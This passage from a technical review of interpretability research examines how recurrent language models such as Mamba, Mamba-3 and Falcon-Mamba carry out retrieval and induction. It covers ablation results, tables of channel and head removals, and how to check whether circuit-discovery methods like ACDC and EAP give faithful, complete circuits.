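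To find the gather and aggregate heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model until its MMLU score collapsed. They kept the shortest version that still worked and removed its layers one at a time. The last two layers of the shortened model proved essential. In Falcon-Mamba, these were layers 35 and 36 of the original 64. In the shortened Llama, one gather head and one aggregate head in the last two layers were enough to score 66.3%, and removing either lowered the score to about 25%, which is chance level. Falcon-Mamba needed four channels acting as aggregate heads to reach 52.3%.

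They also restricted the remaining heads so that gather heads could draw only on tokens in their own segment and aggregate heads only on the final tokens of segments. MMLU accuracy stayed the same in all three models, which is good evidence that the heads do what their names suggest.

The recurrent models distribute retrieval across more components. Disabling 30 retrieval heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 38.7%, but Llamba-8B's only from 60.7% to 58.1%. A circuit search that deletes components one at a time would therefore identify few important components in Llamba, because the others can compensate for the loss of any single head.

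Arora and colleagues conclude from the recall task that transformers and most recurrent models retrieve information differently, while Bick and colleagues find the same two-stage mechanism in both. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the set-up, since Arora and colleagues tested shallow models on synthetic tasks, while they tested large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks. The tree task partly reconciles the two findings, because a small Mamba also adopts two-layer induction when a short filter can't do the pairing.

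### Removing channels during serial recall

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested serial recall, a behaviour close to induction. Each prompt repeats one token A many times, with random tokens after each copy, and ends with A. They measured the probability each model gave to the tokens that directly followed earlier copies of A. All seven models they tested, including Mamba-130M and Falcon-Mamba-7B, favoured those tokens.

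In the recurrent models, they then scored each channel by the magnitude of u × (gradient of the log-probability of the correct token with respect to u), where u is the channel's value in the block's update to the residual stream. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They zeroed the top-scoring 1%, 5% or 10% of channels and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of random channels. The table shows the share of the recall signal lost, with negative numbers where the signal grew.

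| Model | Channels removed | Lost, top-scoring channels | Lost, random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% |
| Mamba-130M | 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 5% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 10% | 90.4% | 38.5% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1% | −17.2% | 9.6% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 5% | 68.2% | 43.2% |
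| RecurrentGemma-9B | 10% | 96.9% | 58.9% |

The 5% rows are the strongest evidence that a small set of channels does the copying. The results at 1% are erratic, with random removal nearly doubling the signal in Mamba-130M and doing more damage than targeted removal in Falcon-Mamba. At 10%, random removal destroys much of the signal, probably because zeroing so many channels disrupts the model in general.

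Bajaj and colleagues claim only that these channels and induction heads matter for the same behaviour, not that they are equivalent. The score also applies to what a block adds to the residual stream after the convolution, the SSM and the skip branch have all acted, so it can't show which of them does the copying.

They also tested a harder version in which the model had to match two tokens instead of one. Each of five episodes consisted of a distinct context token, the shared token A and a target, and the prompt ended with one of the context tokens and A. The two Mamba models were less reliable than the others, especially for episodes near the end of the prompt. In Mamba-130M, removing the top 5% of channels reduced the signal by 64.1%, compared with 27.3% for random channels.

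The convolution's reach may be part of the difficulty. If the layer stores an episode one token after the target, the context token is three positions back and would have to be read by slice −3, which is zero in Mamba-370M. If the smaller model has the same defect, some other layer must carry the context token forward, but nobody has tested this.

### How much of a previous-token head the convolution replaces

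The claim that Mamba's short convolution replaces previous-token heads is well supported for induction on neighbouring tokens. Layer 17 of Mamba-130M gets nearly all of its information about A, the first token of the pair, from its own convolution. Small models can't learn adjacent pairs without a convolution, and a single Mamba layer can perform induction that takes two attention layers.

A previous-token head writes information about the previous token into the residual stream, where several later heads can read it. Mamba's convolution passes its result mainly to the SSM of the same layer, so another layer that needs the shifted token has to compute it with its own convolution. In a circuit graph, a previous-token head is therefore a node with edges to later heads, whereas the convolution is a part inside a node.

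The replacement is also limited in range. Beyond two or three tokens, the SSM has to move the information, and Mamba can then fall back on a two-layer mechanism much like a transformer's. "Replaces previous-token heads" describes the convolution's role in layer 17 well, but it doesn't fit Falcon-Mamba answering a multiple-choice question, and it can't apply to recurrent models in general because some have no short convolution.

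### Why one token late

Wang and colleagues also found the delay in IOI. They changed both names in each prompt, patched the SSM input in every layer of Mamba-130M one token at a time, and measured the change in the logit difference between the two names. The inputs that mattered were always at the token directly after a name. Their prompts had two names and the Mamba-370M prompts had three, so the delay doesn't depend on using three names.

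The reason Mamba does this is unknown. Storing the pair at B would in principle work just as well, because slices 0 and −1 would supply both tokens. Several explanations fit the equations, but none has been proven.

One possible explanation for the one-token delay is that it helps the layer select what to store. The step size and the write both depend on the SSM input, so a layer that writes "Martha" one token late can take the following word into account. In ordinary text, the next token often shows whether a name has ended or what role it plays. Transformers do something comparable when a gather head collects an answer option at the line break that follows it. Two observations count against this explanation. For multi-token names in Mamba-370M, the trace in the state appears after the first token, before the name is complete. In random sequences, the next token carries no information, though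 behavior the model learned from real text could persist there.

Another possible explanation is that the delay is an accident of training. If both layouts work equally well, small differences at the start of training could determine which one a model learns. But then we would expect a more even split, and Arora and colleagues found the delay in nine out of ten models. If each layout were equally likely, the chance of nine or more models sharing a layout would be about 2%. Their models shared a design and differed only in width and learning rate, so they aren't ten independent trials, but the preference looks systematic. Training might still favour the delay for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, such as how the filter weights are initialized.

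Retraining small models with one slice fixed at zero would help distinguish these explanations. If a model with slice −2 removed stores pairs at B and performs just as well, the delay isn't needed for the task. Results from the models with a kernel of two already suggest that it isn't.

### Mamba-3 reads the previous input inside the recurrence

The layers of Mamba-3 have no short convolution. They also drop the activation function that came after it. In their place, the recurrence has an extra term. Leaving aside the rotation that Mamba-3 applies to the state, it is

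h_t = α_t h_(t−1) + β_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + γ_t B_t x_t

α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t), β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t, γ_t = λ_t Δ_t

Here A_t is a negative number that sets the decay, and B_t excludes the step size, which appears in β_t and γ_t instead. The layer computes the new quantity λ_t, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. When λ_t = 1, the middle term vanishes and the recurrence is the same as Mamba-2's. When λ_t is close to 0 at every token, the layer writes each token almost entirely one position late, so Mamba-3 could produce the off-by-one pattern without a convolution.

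*Mamba-3* describes the extra term as a convolution of width two on the writes. The model also adds learned biases to B_t and C_t. The paper hypothesizes that because these biases don't depend on the token, they let the SSM pass on recent inputs whatever their content, a little like a fixed filter. Its ablations, on models with 440 million parameters, measure perplexity (lower is better).

| Variant | Perplexity |
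|---|---|
| no previous-input term, no biases | 16.68 |
| previous-input term only | 16.49 |
| biases only | 15.81 |
| both (standard Mamba-3) | 15.72 |
| both, plus a short convolution | 15.85 |

Adding the convolution back made the model slightly worse, which supports leaving it out. Most of the improvement came from the biases, though. The previous-input term lowered perplexity by 0.19 without the biases but by only 0.09 with them.

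Mamba-3's extra term, B_(t−1) x_(t−1), can't replace the convolution in induction within one layer. In the first version of Mamba, the convolution mixes tokens A and B before the layer computes the key and the value, so the layer can store B under the key A. In Mamba-3, the extra term takes both key and value from the earlier token, and B_t x_t takes both from the current one, so their sum stores A under A and B under B. To store B under A, Mamba-3 would need an earlier layer to copy A to B's position, as in a transformer or in the small Mamba that learned the tree task without a convolution. The biases could help an earlier layer do that. The ablations measure prediction of ordinary text, so they can't confirm that Mamba-3 works this way.

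A search built on convolution slices would need several changes for Mamba-3. The slice edges disappear, and the nearest equivalent is an edge for the previous write:

patched h_t = h_t − β_t B_(t−1) x_(t−1) + β_t × corrupted (B_(t−1) x_(t−1))

In the full model, the rotation must also multiply both of these terms. A slice weight is the same for every prompt, but β_t depends on the current token, so researchers have to choose whether to keep β_t at its clean value.

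This patch also doesn't cut off the previous token completely. The state h_(t−1) already contains the same write with weight γ_(t−1), and this part decays by a factor of α_t at the next step. The write's total weight in h_t is therefore α_t γ_(t−1) + β_t. If λ is 0.5, Δ is 0.2 at both tokens and α_t is 0.9, each part is 0.09, so the patch replaces only half of what the state holds about the previous token. Removing all of it requires replacing both parts.

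In other respects, Mamba-3 is easier to analyze. It has no convolution or activation function before the SSM, so each SSM input depends on the residual stream at only one token. Cutting the weight between two tokens therefore removes the earlier token's write from what the later one reads and leaves no copies in neighbouring inputs, although the earlier token still affects the decay. If induction takes two layers in Mamba-3, the step that moves information about A to B's position becomes an edge between layers. A search can find that edge without examining the inside of a node, provided its graph has separate nodes for each token position. Researchers would also have to give the feed-forward blocks their own nodes, since Mamba-3 alternates them with its recurrent layers.

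## Check whether the circuit found is right

ACDC and edge attribution patching return a graph for any behaviour, even one that no small part of the model carries out, so the graph has to be tested separately. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used three criteria for their IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. A faithful circuit behaves like the whole model, a complete one leaves out nothing that could still do the task, and a minimal one has no unnecessary edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to published circuits.

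The table compares that IOI circuit with the one Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in Mamba-370M and lists the checks in the order one would run them.

| Check | GPT-2 Small | Mamba-370M |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate everything outside the circuit | kept 87% of the logit difference | passed, with 88% accuracy on held-out prompts |
| Circuit outscores the full model as often as the reverse | failed | not run |
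| Ablate the circuit and leave the rest | more damage than from random edges, but the rest still tracks the model | run only for single layers |
| No needless edges | failed | failed, without a formal test |
| More faithful than random circuits | passed | not run |
| Same result with another ablation, score, seed or model size | score shifts with the ablation | mostly not run |

### New prompts, with only the circuit intact

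The first check is to run the circuit on prompts that the search never used, with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value. The study has only four similar templates, so its held-out prompts test the circuit on new names, places and objects but not on new kinds of sentence.

Accuracy also doesn't show how often the circuit and the full model disagree on individual prompts. The full model is wrong on about 4% of prompts and the circuit on 12%, so exactly one of them is right on between 8% and 16% of prompts. Haklay and colleagues measure agreement more directly with "hard faithfulness", the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same top token.

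Shi and colleagues' equivalence test is stricter. It compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. A circuit that matches the model should score higher about half the time, and the test allowed 40% to 60%. All four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers failed. The Mamba circuit would probably fail too, because its mean normalised logit difference is 0.84 and the full model's is close to 1, but these averages don't show how often the circuit scores higher than the model.

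### How far the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model into a graph, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to substitute, which tokens to patch, whether the patch destroys or restores the clean signal, and whether to patch the circuit or the rest of the model. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

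The 87% for GPT-2 Small came from replacing whole nodes with their averages at specific tokens. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which fits the original claim better, the median rose well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with averages, and lower when ablating at every token than at specific ones. The order of the two names in the first clause also affected the scores.

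The score also depends on how it is averaged. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average gave a lower score than computing the ratio for each prompt and then averaging. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's code computes the ratio for each prompt, so a few prompts with small denominators could distort their score of 0.84. In GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. For Mamba-370M, only the averages are available.

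Miller and colleagues also show that the right circuit can depend on the ablation. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same on the clean and corrupted prompts. Resampling this edge therefore changes nothing, but zeroing it breaks the program, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Once they matched the reference circuit to the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

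They recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and testing a circuit that specifies token positions by ablating at those positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did both, but they tested the finished circuit with only one kind of replacement, values from another valid IOI sentence.

### Ablate the circuit and leave the rest

The opposite test corrupts the circuit's own edges and leaves everything else clean. If the model still predicts the right name, the circuit is incomplete. In Mamba-370M, this would mean patching the 500 or so edges of the positional graph and leaving the other 24,000 alone. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't run this test. Their closest experiment zeroed the contribution of one layer at a time, which removes every edge out of that layer, including edges the search had discarded.

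Shi and colleagues offer a strict and a lenient ablation test. The strict one ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's score still rises and falls with the full model's score from prompt to prompt. If it does, some task information has survived and the circuit fails. Only the induction circuit passed. The lenient one compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating equally many random edges. Ablating each of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random edges from outside it, and for three of the four it also did more than ablating random edges from the whole model.

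The damage from ablating a circuit is a poor measure of its quality by itself, though. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test on heads, ablating the IOI circuit hurt GPT-2 Small more than ablating the entire model. Shi and colleagues saw this pattern with resample ablation but not with zero ablation. Resampling everything reproduces the corrupted run, where the normalised logit difference is 0, so a Mamba circuit whose removal pushed it below 0 would not be better than one whose removal brought it to exactly 0.

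The Mamba circuit may also be incomplete, because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's run tended to delete edges that push strongly towards the wrong answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes ACDC as deleting an edge only if the absolute change in the score is below the threshold, a rule that would keep those edges.

### Needless edges and random circuits

Shi and colleagues test whether a circuit needs each of its edges by comparing them with randomly added ones. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's edges and record how much the score changes, and they repeat this thousands of times. Removing an edge of the original circuit should change the score more than nearly all of these removals do. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small failed this test, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. In the circuit for the "1517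 to 15" task, about half could be removed.

The positional graph of Mamba-370M has the same problem. Layer 39's 13 edges at earlier tokens could be removed with almost no effect, and several edges at name 1 carry identical values in the clean and corrupted runs.

The random-circuit check guards against a different mistake, crediting the search for a result that any circuit of that size would achieve. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from the embedding to the output until it has the chosen number of edges. They draw 100 and require the circuit being tested to be more faithful than 90% of them. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges.

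On Mamba-370M this control would take about 100 runs over the prompts. The circuit would probably pass easily, because a random 2% of the positional edges has only about a 1 in 50 chance of including layer 39's edge to the output at the last token. A harder control would keep the 184 edges that bring names into layer 39 and that layer's five outgoing edges at the last token, then draw the remaining 300 or more at random. If such circuits also reached 85% accuracy, the search would have identified little besides layer 39.

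### Repeat the search with something changed

In transformers, repeating circuit discovery with different settings or prompts can produce a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. In a Llama model on the "1517 to 15" task, changing how EAP with integrated gradients combines scores and which replacement values it uses cut the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086. On IOI, two variants of the method had an overlap of 0.071. Wu and colleagues found that drawing new prompts from the same distribution can change the circuit, and propose a variant of EAP that reduces this effect.

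*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found with different methods and different prompts. On a task in which Qwen has to keep track of which property belongs to which object, circuits from EAP with integrated gradients had a faithfulness of 0.80, while those from plain EAP had 0.25. In GPT-2, a circuit found on a sequence-completion task scored below zero on IOI, but one found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. A search therefore seems to find a circuit for the prompts it is given, which may cover only part of a task or more than one.

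Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeated their greedy search for layers that must move information between tokens on every pairing of template and corruption, and it returned layers 39 and 15 each time. Their EAP and ACDC results also agree on layer 39, but this isn't an independent check because the ACDC run started from a graph that EAP had pruned and used the same score. They did not report repeating the search with new random seeds, another score or a second Mamba model. *CircuitKIT* packages methods that work on different principles so that users can compare the circuits they return, and that kind of comparison is still missing here.

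### The state sink: two sets of heads for one effect

The most thorough causal controls in a Mamba model come from *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* by Yuhang Jiang and Bowen Zhang, which studies the state sink rather than IOI. The state sink is the unusually strong response of Mamba's step size to boundary tokens, such as line breaks or the marker at the start of a text.

They first probed each unit, a channel in Mamba or a head in Mamba-2. They called a unit a specialist if its step size rose well above its usual level for the start marker but for no other kind of boundary token. They then intervened on the specialists and measured how much the model's loss rose on two targets: the first eight tokens after the start marker, and places where the next token is a line break. Each extra nat of loss divides the probability of the right token by about 2.7.

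The study planned to test four checkpoints (Mamba-130M, Mamba-2.8B, and Mamba-2 with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters), six interventions, seven sets of units, six ranges of layers, four tasks and three seeds. It evaluated 6,048 of the 12,096 combinations because two of the tasks were postponed. Each combination used 30 documents. For every set of specialists, the study also silenced the same number of other units, chosen at random, and reported the difference. The main Mamba-2 results used 30 random draws.

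The probe worked fairly well in the first version of Mamba. Silencing the specialist channels of Mamba-130M raised the loss after the start marker by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels, on both text collections. In Mamba-2.8B, the difference was 2.13 nats on one collection and 1.64 on the other.

In Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang compared the specialists with an equal number of heads that had the highest step-size activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets of 254 heads shared only 13. The table shows how much more the loss rose than it did with random heads.

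| Heads silenced, Mamba-2 2.7B | After the start marker | Before a line break |
|---|---|---|
| all 254 specialists | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| all 254 most active heads | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| the 13 shared heads | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| the 241 other specialists | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| the 241 other most active heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The two sets have similar effects, but the 13 heads they share account for much of the similarity. After the start marker, the most active heads have no unusual effect once the shared heads are excluded. Before a line break, the unshared heads in both sets still matter. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removing the 240 specialists outside the overlap did less harm than removing random heads, so very few of the heads labeled as specialists mattered for the effect.

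The next comparison used the same specialists but varied the intervention on them. Each cell gives the rise in loss after the start marker, followed by the rise before a line break.

| Model | Step size zeroed | Step size held at its median | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 3.02, 0.93 | 0.30, 0.65 | 3.97, 1.15 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 1.71, 0.03 | 0.39, 3.03 | 1.87, 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 0.10, −0.08 | 0.09, −0.03 | 1.49, 3.74 |
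| Mamba-2 2.7B | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.03, 0.16 | 1.73, 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, the intervention removed only the input-dependent part of the step size and left a learned constant in place. This changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3. The probe therefore reads a signal that accounts for little of the heads' effect. The Mamba results aren't directly comparable, because there the intervention zeroed the whole step size. The 7.3 also depends on the text, since silencing the same heads on the other collection raised the loss before a line break by only 1.64. Jiang and Zhang registered their main predictions in advance but added the head-set and step-size comparisons while revising the paper.

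A retrieval test, in which the model had to find one fact in 1,024 tokens of text, complicates the contrast between the two versions. Mamba-2.8B and the larger Mamba-2 succeeded in all 30 trials. Both failed every trial after losing their specialists, but succeeded in every trial after losing a random set of units of the same size. Jiang and Zhang then silenced non-specialists with especially large step-size activations, and Mamba-2 still succeeded every time while Mamba-2.8B failed every time. So in the first version of Mamba, too, more than one set of units can be essential to the same ability.

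They suspect that the probe fails in Mamba-2 because all the channels of a head share one step size, so each head has to handle several kinds of boundary token. Coarser units alone don't make specialists this rare. When they grouped the channels of Mamba-2.8B at random, in groups of up to 64, specialists still made up 29 to 30% of the units, compared with 5% in Mamba-2. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

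### What the state sink means for an edge search

Jiang and Zhang's study uses a probe to select heads by their activity, then silences them and measures the loss on ordinary text. ACDC and EAP select edges by their effect on the output, use values from a matched prompt and score one task. The probe's failure in Mamba-2 therefore doesn't show that either method would fail there.

Removing either set of heads greatly harmed performance, so the two sets are not interchangeable circuits. If they could stand in for each other, removing just one would have done little harm. A complete circuit would therefore need heads from both.

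ACDC could discard heads that matter as a group if each one's effect falls below its threshold. After the start marker, removing the 241 specialists outside the overlap does 0.82 nats more damage than removing random heads, or about 0.003 nats per head if the damage is spread evenly. A search with a threshold of 0.01 nats could delete them one after another. EAP runs a similar risk when it keeps only the top-ranked edges. The results also favour keeping a Mamba-2 head's output as a node when splitting the head into parts, since a graph that tracked only the step size would miss most of the effect.

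Jiang and Zhang recommend finding a second set with a different kind of method, then ablating the members unique to each set. Their check took two extra ablation runs and carries over directly to Mamba. For Mamba-370M, the second set could come from a search that copies clean values into the corrupted run.

### Replications and later models

Searches of arXiv and the web up to early December 2026 found no run of ACDC or EAP on Mamba-2, Mamba-3 or a hybrid of Mamba and attention. They also found no replication of the IOI circuit, in Mamba-370M or any other size, although they could have missed a run reported in an appendix. The closest to a replication is Wang, Ge and colleagues' result that names enter the state one token late in Mamba-130M. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that interpretability research still focuses on transformers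 even though tools such as Mamba Lens exist.

Researchers have studied the later models by ablation instead. Endy and colleagues cut connections between tokens in Mamba-2. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) removed components from RecurrentGemma and Jamba, which mix recurrent and attention layers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used size-matched controls in its ablations of a hybrid vision model.

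Bick and colleagues give the clearest hint of what an edge search might find in a hybrid model. In Zamba2-7B, they stopped nine attention heads from collecting information at the last token, without changing any recurrent layers. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%, while accuracy on tasks that test stored knowledge stayed at about 70%. For retrieval, many of the important edges in such a model may therefore lead to a few attention heads, and the transformer versions of ACDC and EAP already handle attention heads. The recurrent layers could still prepare the information those heads collect, and a search would need nodes for both to show this.
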